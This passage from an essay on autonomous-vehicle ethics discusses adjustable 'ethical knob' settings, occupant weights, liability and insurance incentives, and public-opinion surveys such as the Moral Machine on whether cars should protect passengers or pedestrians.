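In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a dial with three positions that lets the passenger choose how the car responds to unavoidable accidents. An earlier version of their work, *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argued outright that only the passenger should decide. The 2017 article explores the legal consequences of letting the passenger decide.

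| Position | Passenger or one pedestrian | Passenger or several pedestrians | Passenger's liability to people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | Saves the passenger | Saves the passenger | Probably no crime, but damages and a higher insurance premium |
| Impartial | Follows a default or picks at random | Saves the pedestrians | As above, if the car hits the one pedestrian |
| Altruistic | Saves the pedestrian | Saves the pedestrians | None, since the car spares them |

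The defense of necessity is the likely way to avoid criminal liability. In most legal systems it requires a proportionate response to a present danger that the person did not cause and could not otherwise avoid. Contissa and colleagues think it would excuse a human driver who stays on course to save himself, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who makes the same choice for a passenger is not in danger, so the defense may not apply. They think no jurisdiction would accept a program that kills several people to save one. The dial returns the choice to someone whose own life is at stake, who can then use the same defense as a human driver.

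A weak point in that reasoning is that a passenger who sets the dial in the driveway faces no present danger. Contissa and colleagues treat the timing as decisive in another case, where the passenger is safe but the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. A human driver could argue in his defense that he merely let the car continue on its path. They deny that defense to anyone who chose the car's behavior in advance, and require the car to minimize deaths whatever the dial's position. If choosing in advance rules out that defense, a court might well decide that it also rules out a defense based on present danger.

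A second version of the dial turns continuously. Its position *x*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the importance of a third party's. The occupant weight is therefore *x* / (1 − *x*), so a position of 0.6 gives a weight of 1.5. The car multiplies each person's importance by their chance of death and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9:

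- swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- stay on course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car chooses the option with the lower score, so it swerves, which scores 0.30, rather than staying on course, which scores 0.36. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would hit the pedestrian, although an impartial car would still swerve. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the original scores become 1.20 for swerving and 0.72 for staying on course, so the car stays on course. Contissa and colleagues do not say which of the four passengers chooses the setting.

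Small changes near the top of the scale have large effects. The last column of the table below gives the highest risk of death the car would impose on one passenger to save one pedestrian from certain death.

| Dial position | Occupant weight | Highest risk to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

With the dial set to 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that a defence of necessity could excuse this, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. If the dial offers an illegal setting, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger. They credit this point to the philosopher Patrick Lin, whose *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014) is an early attack on adjustable ethics settings.

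The dial might also affect ordinary driving. If the planner used the same weight there, the car in the lane example would stop giving the cyclist extra room at 0.80 and start moving towards the cyclist above 0.95. A parent who turned the dial up for fear of a rare disaster would also change how the car passed every cyclist.

Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues have tried letting the car set the dial itself. They evolved a population of neural networks over simulated collisions to balance the passenger's preferences with social values. This may produce better settings, but the passenger no longer really makes the choice, which was the main reason for having a dial.

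### Putting a price on self-protection

Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for an egoistic setting because it makes injuries to third parties more likely. In lecture slides, they describe a preliminary simulation of how such a charge might change behavior. Each of 1,000 cars starts with its dial at a random setting and adjusts it with experience. At each of 1,000 steps, the cars go through 1,000 accidents, each forcing a choice between one passenger and one pedestrian. When selfish choices cost little, the population soon becomes egoistic. At a medium cost it settles more slowly, and at a high cost it becomes altruistic.

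The slides don't specify how high the cost must be, but the lane example allows a rough estimate. Suppose an owner drives 10,000 miles a year, passes four cyclists per mile, and values their own life at $10 million when deciding what to pay for safety. If the car stays in the middle of its lane instead of moving 20 cm away from each cyclist, the owner's risk of death falls by 8 in 100,000 a year, a benefit worth $800 to them. Expected deaths among other people rise by 32 in 100,000 a year. If insurers pay $2 million for each death and pass on the cost, the owner's premium rises by $640, which is less than the benefit, so the owner still prefers the selfish setting. If insurers pay $5 million, the premium rises by $1,600 and the owner chooses to give cyclists more room.

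In effect, the owner acts with an occupant weight equal to the value they put on their own life divided by the compensation for someone else's. For an owner who values their own life at $10 million, the weight is 5 if payouts are $2 million and 2 if they are $5 million. The courts and legislators who set the compensation for a death would therefore be choosing the weight indirectly, and it would be higher for the rich. With $5 million payouts, an owner who would pay three times as much for the same safety would have a weight of 6 instead of 2, and could afford to keep the car in the middle of the lane.

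A premium also works only if the insurer knows the setting and can estimate its effect. Even generous compensation reaches the cyclist's family only after the cyclist has died, and it does not amount to the cyclist's consent.

### When every owner chooses self-protection

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that passengers themselves would be worse off if they could choose the setting freely. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. They proposed a mandatory setting for all cars that minimizes harm to everyone affected.

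In an invented example, Johanna and another owner often share a road, and each can set their car to be impartial or self-protecting. The numbers are each owner's chances in a million of dying in a year, Johanna's first.

| | Other owner impartial | Other owner self-protecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna impartial** | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| **Johanna self-protecting** | 3, 7 | 6, 6 |

Protecting herself cuts Johanna's risk from 4 to 3 if the other owner is impartial, and from 7 to 6 if the other owner is self-protecting. The other owner can reason the same way, so both choose self-protection and each faces a risk of 6, when impartiality by both would have given each a risk of 4. Promising to stay impartial would not help much, because each would gain by secretly breaking the promise. Bracanović reports that Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning owners to switch to self-protection once they notice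 selfish owners taking advantage of them.

Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarizes an example in which three people ride in two cars, two in one and one in the other. If only one car can be saved, a mandatory setting sacrifices the car with one person, so one person dies. If each car instead protects its own occupants and chance decides which car is lost, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Someone who doesn't know which seat they will have faces a one-in-three chance of death under the mandatory setting and a one-in-two chance under the selfish settings.

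In both examples, the people who impose the danger are also the people who suffer it. In the table, a self-protecting car lowers its owner's risk by 1 and raises someone else's by 3. If all of that 3 falls on other owners, universal self-protection leaves each owner worse off by 2. But if four-fifths of it falls on pedestrians who own no such car, each owner saves 1 and receives only 0.6 from the other car. Each owner's risk then falls from 4 to 3.6, while pedestrians bear an extra 2.4 for each owner. With these numbers, owners no longer face a dilemma once more than two-thirds of the added harm falls on non-owners.

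The lane example is even further from a prisoner's dilemma. When every car stays in the middle instead of giving the cyclist an extra 20 cm, the people in both cars are safer and twice as many cyclists die. Owners who never cycle have no selfish reason to want a mandatory setting, and might vote together against it. A mandatory setting could still be right, but the reason would be fairness to cyclists, whose agreement would also have to count.

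The result also depends on what happens when two self-protecting cars meet. Sell (2023), in *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, compares the prisoner's dilemma with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. If two self-protecting cars each had a risk of 8 in the table instead of 6, Johanna would do better against a self-protecting car by staying impartial, which carries a risk of 7. Some owners would then exploit others who give way, but self-protection would not spread to everyone. Sell also warns that human drivers might bully any car they know will swerve.

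Owners may be less selfish than the game assumes. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl found that people would take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. A high enough premium could also change the payoffs. If self-protection cost Johanna more than one chance in a million is worth to her, she would stay impartial without a mandate.

Bracanović also rejects a mandatory setting, because it would replace people's own moral judgment with the state's in the situations where that judgment matters most. He argues that even an ethics committee that could freeze time before a crash and decide at leisure whom to sacrifice would be using people without their agreement. He does not think a majority vote would make the setting right either. He concludes that cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another. That may be coherent for rare dilemmas, but a car without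 such rules still has to choose how much room to give a cyclist.

Gogoll and Müller turn to the state because they doubt that private parties can keep to a cooperative standard. Carmakers could try to agree on one, but if customers disliked it, the first company to break it would gain sales.

### What a carmaker would choose

Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes-Benz made the best-known statement of a manufacturer's preference in October 2016, when he said that the car should save the person inside it. Headlines announced that Mercedes would put its drivers first. Within days, its parent company, Daimler, told Autohub, a German motoring site, that these reports misrepresented him. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh human lives against each other, and that the law in Germany and elsewhere forbids it. The company also said it had made no decision in favor of occupants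 and would implement whatever the law and public acceptance allowed.

Daimler's correction was more acceptable than the original remark, but it gave engineers less guidance, because a cost function compares risks to different people anyway. Daimler promised to follow the law, but the question was not yet settled in law, as the German government had set up its ethics commission only weeks earlier. Buyers who read both statements could not find out which one described the software.

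Von Hugo's remark did fit car buyers' preferences. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) that people approve of cars that sacrifice passengers for the greater good but would rather ride in ones that protect them. Contissa and colleagues expect this preference to lead manufacturers to favour occupants, since pedestrians have no say in which cars people buy. Automotive IQ's *The Only Way is Ethics for Self-Driving Cars* suggests that SUV buyers already put their own safety ahead of other people's, though people also buy SUVs for luggage space and fashion.

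Product liability gives manufacturers the opposite incentive. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California allowed bystanders to sue the maker of a defective car. It reasoned that they deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect what they buy. Many American courts treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If a cyclist died, the family's lawyers could rerun the planner with a lower occupant weight and show that the cyclist would have lived, and lawyers for a dead passenger's family could do the same with a higher weight. A company that expects both lawsuits has a reason to choose a weight near 1, which it could defend to either jury.

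A manufacturer may have an even stronger reason not to write down how it weighs occupants' lives against other people's. In 1973, a General Motors engineer named Edward Ivey calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. Plaintiffs used his memo against the company for decades. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury that had heard about the memo awarded $4.9 billion in a case about a burned family, though the judge later reduced the award. A manufacturer that learns its cost function from human drivers never has to write such a document, but its cars may balance those lives worse than cars whose engineers chose a number openly.

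Bad publicity also hurts a manufacturer more when the victim is someone outside the car. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, less than three years after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year. Lin had warned in *Autonomes Fahren*, a German handbook on automated driving, that the industry could face a backlash if it seemed not to take ethics seriously, and that it needed to set accurate public expectations.

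Trade secrecy makes it hard to form accurate expectations. In 2022, Waymo won a preliminary court order that kept parts of its California permit application out of the public record, including details of how it would handle emergencies. A company has a fair claim to protect its code and maps from competitors. That claim is much weaker for an occupant weight or a cap on the risk to bystanders, since a competitor who learned that the weight was 1.5 would be no closer to building a working planner. Secrecy also prevents Millar's kind of consent, because passengers cannot agree to a setting they aren't allowed to know.

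### When the operator owns the car

Most of this debate is about people who buy a car and keep it for years. A robotaxi passenger doesn't own the car or choose its settings, and may be on board for only ten minutes. A company could offer the choice in its app, but thousands of strangers a day could then change the behavior of cars for which it is liable.

Without a dial, the legal benefit that Contissa and colleagues hoped for disappears. The operator chose the setting and is never in danger itself, so, like the programmer, it has a doubtful claim to the defense of necessity. Passengers can choose only which company to call, and that doesn't let them choose a setting if the companies keep their settings secret.

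Fleet ownership removes part of the game between owners. When two cars from the same fleet meet, a self-protecting setting in each would only shift risk from one of the company's passengers to another. The company pays for the injury either way, so it has good reason to minimize the total harm. In a city with two or three large fleets that meet constantly, a lasting agreement would be easier to reach than among a million private owners. But the agreement would cover the risks fleets impose on each other's passengers. It would give them no similar reason to protect pedestrians, whose safety would still depend on liability and reputation.

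*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) notes that industry reports contain comparatively little about how operators divide risk between occupants and third parties. It quotes an exception from Nuro, which built small delivery vehicles with nobody on board. Nuro wrote that such a vehicle can put the safety of people ahead of its contents in an unavoidable collision. That promise is easy to make for a vehicle without occupants, but an operator that carries passengers would have to give a number or a cap to tell the public as much.

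### A choice within legal limits

A menu restricted by law is a middle option between a free choice and a single setting for everyone. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes one designed at the University of Sheffield. The user picks one of six ethical theories on the car's screen. The choice has no effect as long as the car has a safe maneuver. If the car cannot avoid a collision, it compares the available maneuvers with the user's theory and with legal requirements stored in its memory.

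Each theory puts eight concerns in a different order. The first three decide most cases:

| Theory | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Harm the fewest people | Do the least damage to any person | Spare passengers and people outside equally |
| Distributive justice | Do the least damage to any person | Harm the fewest people | Spare passengers and people outside equally |
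| Deontology | Spare people outside, and children on board | Harm the fewest people | Do the least damage to any person |
| Kantian ethics | Spare people outside | Harm the fewest people | Spare passengers |
| Altruism | Spare people outside | Spare passengers | Harm the fewest people |
| Ethical egoism | Spare passengers | Spare people outside | Harm the fewest people |

Of the settings, only deontology distinguishes between children and adults on board, because only an adult can accept the risk of the trip. The legal requirements would vary by country. Millan Blanquel and colleagues give the example of a rule that would forbid the car to sacrifice two or more people to save one, and would allow egoism only when the numbers of people inside and outside the car are equal.

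The design had not yet been simulated, and it has a problem in Millar's tunnel case, where the car must hit either a child or a wall. The car is supposed to choose the maneuver that satisfies the most constraints. Hitting the child violates one concern, sparing people outside the car, while hitting the wall violates two, sparing passengers and not colliding with objects. If each concern counts as a constraint, the car kills the child even when Steve, the passenger, has chosen altruism. To respect his choice, the car would have to compare the maneuvers on each concern in order of priority and decide by the first one on which they differ.

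The limit on egoism also has a gap, because it compares numbers of people but not their risks. With one passenger and one pedestrian, the numbers are equal, so a car on the egoistic setting could still kill the pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. A limit on the occupant weight would close the gap. If the law restricted the continuous dial to weights between 0.5 and 2, an egoistic passenger could not make the car kill a pedestrian unless the alternative carried at least a 50% risk to the passenger.

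Within that range, the dial would often make no difference. At every setting, the car in the lane example would give the cyclist 20 cm more room, and the aircraft with the failed engine would land in the field. The passenger's choice would matter only when the options were close. For example, if swerving carried a 60% risk of death for the passenger and staying on course would certainly kill a pedestrian, the passenger's setting would determine whether the pedestrian lived. The car would swerve at a weight of 1 and stay on course at a weight of 2.

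A setting that could be changed in only one direction would avoid this. It would start at a common weight and let an adult traveling alone accept more risk than the standard requires, within a limit. Steve could then tell the car to spare the child, and his choice would put nobody outside the car in more danger. Someone other than Steve or the car's manufacturer would still have to set the starting weight. Geisslinger and colleagues, who had to pick weights for their own planner, think such numbers should come from a consensus among all road users.

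## Using public opinion to set the trade-off

Researchers have surveyed road users since at least 2015, usually by describing a crash and asking whom the car should save. Most people want the car to save the larger group. They are much less consistent about how one occupant's life compares with one pedestrian's, which a designer would need to know to choose an occupant weight.

### Approving of sacrifice and buying protection

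Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (confidence interval 69–82%). The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

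Participants were less enthusiastic about owning such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a relative and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to reduce total deaths. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a setting for other people's cars, but 33 as a setting for participants' own cars.

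Participants also resisted making the sacrifice compulsory. In the fifth survey, they rated its morality at a median of 70 out of 100, but their average support for enforcing it by law stayed below the midpoint, even for a car that would save ten people (interval 33–46). In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

These results make it hard to say what following public opinion would mean. Participants called one rule moral but preferred a different one as buyers, and they did not want the government to impose the rule they had called moral. A regulator could cite the same surveys for or against a mandate.

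The purchase figures are the least reliable, because nobody in 2015 could buy a driverless car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected early opinion on a new public issue and might not last. Since then, many people have ridden in Waymo's cars without knowing how the planner weighs their lives, so passengers evidently do not need a promise of absolute priority before getting in. This doesn't refute the surveys, because Waymo has not told its passengers that a car would sacrifice them.

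### Forty million decisions

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma had two possible outcomes, which killed different groups of one to five characters. The site varied nine features, including the characters' ages, whether they were inside the car and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

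To separate the features, the team calculated how much more often visitors spared characters with one feature than characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for younger characters than for older ones. Since one group always died, visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

The preference for pedestrians over passengers ranked eighth of the nine. It was roughly 0.1 on the published chart, which means visitors spared the pedestrians about 55% of the time. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets (0.58), larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Visitors also gave more weight to whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and to social status, fitness and sex, than to whether people were pedestrians or passengers. Only the preference for staying on course was weaker, at 0.06.

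A figure of 55% could mean that nearly everyone leaned slightly towards pedestrians, or that most people were indifferent and a few always spared them. It doesn't show how many passengers a pedestrian is worth, so a designer can't derive an occupant weight from it.

The results also depend on who visited the site. About 70% of the visitors who described themselves were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education. Eight of the nine effects kept their direction and order. The exception was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the only effect that directly concerns the conflict between occupants and third parties.

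Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by their pattern of answers. The groups differed widely in how much weight they gave to age, sex and status, but all three showed a weak preference for pedestrians, of about the same strength. This result favors using public opinion to set the trade-off, because a common rule on occupants and pedestrians might meet less cultural disagreement than one on age.

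### Imagining oneself in the car or on the crosswalk

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested how far such answers depend on the role people imagine and the time they have to decide. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports six online studies of Americans and a laboratory study of 128 people in Denmark. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In the first study, the car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian on a crosswalk, and participants had 5 or 30 seconds to choose. The laboratory study used 28 dilemmas with different numbers of people and raised the longer time limit to 60 seconds.

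The table shows how often participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrians.

| Imagined role | First study, short limit | First study, long limit | Laboratory, short limit | Laboratory, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 18% | 29% | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 24% | 38% | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 23% | 42% | 55% | 58% |

People tended to favor the side they imagined themselves on, but in the first study most of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to spare the pedestrian. In the laboratory study, where each person answered in all three roles, a majority chose to sacrifice pedestrians when answering as the passenger.

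Time pressure made people less likely to sacrifice pedestrians in both studies, though the first study probably exaggerates the effect. Its software let people overrun the limit, so the researchers dropped anyone in the quick group who took more than about seven seconds and anyone in the slow group who took less. This removed 198 of the 807 participants and weakened the random assignment, because naturally fast deciders remained in the quick group but were dropped from the slow one. In the laboratory study, where the software enforced the limit, time pressure cut the odds of sacrificing pedestrians by 29%, compared with 56% in the first study.

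If people's quick and slow answers differ, the slow ones seem the better guide for a designer. Engineers have months to choose a cost function, so they have no reason to copy snap judgments.

The fifth study found that people's choices depended on where the passenger sat, which is harder to defend. Frank and colleagues showed 302 people a passenger in either the front left seat or the back seat of a car with no steering wheel, and told them that the car drove itself. Moving the passenger to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian (odds ratio 2.23, interval 1.24–4.03). Among those who imagined being the passenger, the share who would do so rose from 18% to 45%. Frank and colleagues think people treated the person in the "driver's" seat as partly in control. Neither passenger could affect the outcome, so the seat should not have mattered. Robotaxi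 passengers often ride in the back, so surveys that show a passenger in front may underestimate how much protection the public would give robotaxi passengers.

A badly drawn picture can even reverse a result. In the sixth study, participants were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. The researchers suspected that some people had thought the red light was the car's. They redrew the scene for the laboratory with a green light for the car and red lights for the pedestrian. Crossing illegally then more than tripled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian. The published intervals for the laboratory results are probably too narrow, because each of the 128 people made 84 decisions and the analysis does not appear to account for that. However, an effect this large is unlikely to be chance.

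Frank and colleagues also found that in the online studies, observers answered much like passengers. They suggest this is because most participants often traveled by car. In the first study, 89% had a driver's license. Even a representative sample of Americans might therefore give too little weight to pedestrians' perspective.

### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a feature, such as a person's sex, should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, chosen to roughly match each country's population. Half had to say which group a car should kill, and the others could also answer that it should treat both equally. Among those who had to choose, 88% saved women over men, but 98% of those offered the equality option said the car should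 treat men and women equally.

Equal treatment was also the most common answer for passengers and pedestrians, and for every other pair except larger versus smaller groups. In another study of 993 Americans, 90% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered traits such as age and sex.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favored equality. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had used a less favorable wording of the equality option in their second study, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality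 fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

The reply, printed alongside Bigman and Gray's article, also contains data from the Moral Machine. After making their decisions, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each feature, and 585,531 moved at least one. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment, and it was the most common position on the slider for passengers and pedestrians. The two teams disagreed about age but got the same result on this question, with different samples and wording. Likewise, in a representative survey of 1,317 Swedes, the average respondent valued passengers and pedestrians equally when neither group was to blame and both consisted of the same kinds of people.

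In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that a car that treats people equally still needs a rule for what to do when one of two people must die. They define an impartial decision as one that certain facts do not influence. To act impartially, the car could stay on course, pick at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They gave 102 people dilemmas about age, sex and social status, each with one of these rules as the impartial option. Participants chose that option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant picking at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Support also varied by trait, from 90% for sex to 41% for age, where most people preferred to save the child.

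Paulo and colleagues did not test trade-offs between passengers and pedestrians. Staying on course, the most popular tie-breaker, would not be neutral between them, because it kills the child in Millar's tunnel case and the occupant in the fallen boulder case. A planner that compares estimated risks would seldom need a tie-breaker, because exact ties are rare.

### Different answers to one question

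Some of these results translate roughly into an occupant weight. If a car must kill either one passenger or one pedestrian, someone with a weight above 1 spares the passenger. If the choice is between two passengers and one pedestrian, someone who spares the pedestrian must have a weight below 0.5.

| Survey | Choice | Most common answer | Implied occupant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon and colleagues, second survey | One passenger or one pedestrian | Do not sacrifice the passenger (77%) | 1 or more |
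| Frank and colleagues, first and second studies | One passenger or one pedestrian | Sacrifice the passenger (about 75%) | Below 1 |
| Frank and colleagues, third study | Two passengers or one pedestrian | Sacrifice the passengers | Below 0.5 |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Passengers or pedestrians, with an equal option | Treat them equally | 1 |
| Moral Machine sliders | Passengers or pedestrians, on a scale | The midpoint | 1 |

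The first two rows come from American online samples that faced nearly the same dilemma, but their majorities took opposite sides. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether the car should sacrifice its passenger, so indifferent respondents could say no. Frank and colleagues made respondents choose between two pictures, one of which showed the car hitting someone on a crosswalk, where drivers must normally yield. Either the forced choice or the crosswalk might explain the reversal, but no experiment has tested the two explanations against each other.

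Using the weights also means assuming that people trade lives against each other at a steady rate. Someone who believes a car must never hit a person on a crosswalk has no such rate, and would give the same answer whether the car carried two passengers or five.

Even if a pollster could learn everyone's true occupant weight, the result would depend on how the pollster combined the weights. In an invented poll of 100 people, 55 want an occupant weight of 3 and 45 want 0.5. The aircraft with the failed engine would land on the road if the pollster used the median, which is 3, but in the field if the pollster used the mean, which is 1.875.

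The mean depends on how the pollster phrases the question. Suppose 55 of 100 people say an occupant should count 3 times as much as a third party, and 45 say half as much. The mean occupant weight is 1.875. If the pollster instead asks how much a third party should count compared with an occupant, the same 55 people answer one third and the other 45 answer 2. The mean is then about 1.08, equivalent to an occupant weight of 0.92. Consider a car that can swerve, with a 60% risk of killing its passenger, or stay on course and certainly kill a pedestrian. It stays on course if the occupant weight is 1.875 and swerves if it is 0.92, even though the respondents' views are the same in both cases.

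### Small risks in place of certain deaths

Nearly all these surveys present scenarios in which people are certain to die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that real driving involves uncertainty about both the outcome and the people involved, and say they left it out to keep the project manageable. As a result, the surveys do not cover the decisions that planners make most often, such as how much room to give a cyclist.

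Krügel and Uhl studied this kind of choice in a representative German survey. Participants used an interactive picture of a road to choose how an automated car should drive among other road users, and each choice changed everyone's chance of a collision. Participants did not simply minimize the number of collisions. They were willing to take some risk themselves for the sake of others, so the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues found between moral approval and self-interest may be milder when the stakes are small risks.

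That seems plausible, because a person who would refuse to buy a car that might drive them into a wall could easily agree to a two-in-a-billion risk to give a cyclist more room. The participants' choices are better evidence for everyday driving than the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions because they resemble the choices that such driving involves, even though participants had to treat every collision as fatal.

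The framing of small risks can also affect survey answers. If an owner passes 40,000 cyclists in a year, those two-in-a-billion risks add up to 8 in 100,000. Both figures describe the same choice, but the second sounds much more serious, and respondents who were shown it might well be less generous.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Researchers have also tried to remove self-interest from the answers. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman ran experiments based on the veil of ignorance, the Rawlsian idea behind Derek Leben's algorithm. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), they asked some participants what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. Those participants were then more likely than others to support a policy that cars minimize deaths.

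The reason is the difference in risk. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten has a 10% chance of dying if the car sacrifices the passenger and a 90% chance if it hits the pedestrians. This reasoning uses Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, which leads to counting lives. Leben's maximin rule is based on a different version.

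The exercise could make a panel or a legislature less selfish, but it cannot show what the right occupant weight is, because it assumes a weight of 1 by giving each person the same chance of being an occupant as of being any particular pedestrian. Participants must also ignore facts that some moral arguments treat as important, such as who chose the trip, which is Kauppinen's main reason for putting more of the risk on occupants.

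### Whether preferences confer authority

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason to consult the public. Even if ethicists agreed on a rule, their work would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. Regulators therefore have good reason to learn what people think, but only to predict how they will react. An unpopular rule may still be right, just as an unpopular tax may be. Awad and colleagues accept this limit, saying that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy.

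Others would give public opinion more power. In 2017, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including members of the Moral Machine team, proposed that a car settle dilemmas by a simulated vote. Their system learned a model of the preferences of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. When a car faced a dilemma, the system would combine the modeled votes to choose an outcome, so the ethics module's rule would come directly from public opinion.

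John Harris attacked the whole approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), denying that a finding about public preferences gives anyone permission to program cars to condemn people outside them. That objection is hard to answer if the survey is the only basis for the programming. Visitors to the Moral Machine were playing what its makers called a "serious game." Nobody told them that their answers would bind anyone, whereas voters know they are taking part in an election. They also heard no arguments from the people who would bear the risk, and they could leave without explaining themselves.

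Some of the visitors' preferences also show why a majority should not always get its way. Visitors spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog, and they favored executives over homeless people. But when they used the sliders, their most common answer on social status was to treat people equally. A car trained on their decisions would have acted on a bias that many of them rejected once they saw it stated. Bigman and Gray add that a forced choice between Black and white pedestrians might reveal racial bias, but that this would not mean people wanted racist cars. Most people would want to rule out such preferences before counting votes, whether or not the law already did so.

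Being inside or outside a car is not a personal trait of this kind, but a majority can still treat the minority unfairly. Drivers who never cycle could outvote cyclists and keep cars in the middle of the lane. Cyclists would then bear a risk that mostly benefits other people, even though their votes counted equally. The third-party cap from the moral arguments would help, since it protects each person outside the car however many people vote against them.

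The case for letting public opinion count is stronger when moral argument leaves a range of defensible answers. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2024), Paulo and Kirchmair defend a role for ordinary people's views in deciding how to regulate self-driving cars. One reason to agree is that philosophers have no special claim to settle what their arguments leave open, such as whether the weight should be 0.8 or 1 and how strict the cap should be. Someone has to choose, the choice affects everyone on the road, and an engineer's preference within that range is no better than anyone else's.

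Public opinion can therefore be used only to choose among rules that treat everyone acceptably, because popular support does not make an unacceptable rule acceptable. People will disagree about which rules are acceptable, and they will need a procedure for settling that too.

### From a poll to a public decision

Nick Reed and colleagues argued in 2021 that the goals coded into automated vehicles need democratic legitimacy. A poll alone cannot provide it, because a pollster chooses the question and no one is accountable for the answer. In a public decision, people know what is at stake, those affected can object, and a body that they can remove or challenge is responsible for the outcome.

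In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed an intermediate step called collective reflective equilibrium, which looks for a policy that fits both data on public attitudes and ethical principles. A strong public preference would count as a reason for a policy, but the people running the process could set it aside if it conflicted with a principle they had better grounds to keep. This would let them reject the preference for sparing executives over homeless people, but it also gives considerable power to whoever decides which preferences to set aside.

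Deliberative polling would give the public more of the work of setting the trade-off. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. The difference between the two surveys shows how much an ordinary poll reflects first impressions.

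For an occupant weight, the survey results suggest what such a panel should do differently:

- It should include enough people who walk, cycle or cannot drive to stop the passengers' view from dominating.
- Each member should consider the same choice as an occupant and as a third party, with the risk stated both per trip and per year.
- Members should see what a weight does before they vote on it, including how many cyclists and how many occupants would die in each lane position.
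- They should vote on the cap separately from the weight, since a low weight does not guarantee any one bystander a limit on risk.

If members still reversed their answers when the passenger moved to the back seat, the organizers would have reason to doubt that the public has a settled preference. If their answers became more stable, the result should be given more weight than that of a much larger poll.

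The panel would not need to agree on one number, since every weight between 0.8 and 2 leads to the same choices in the lane and landing examples. Members could endorse those choices together and vote only on the close calls. But the panel's few dozen members would be chosen by lot, not elected, and could not bind a manufacturer, so a legislature or regulator would still have to turn their recommendation into law.

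## Setting the trade-off by law

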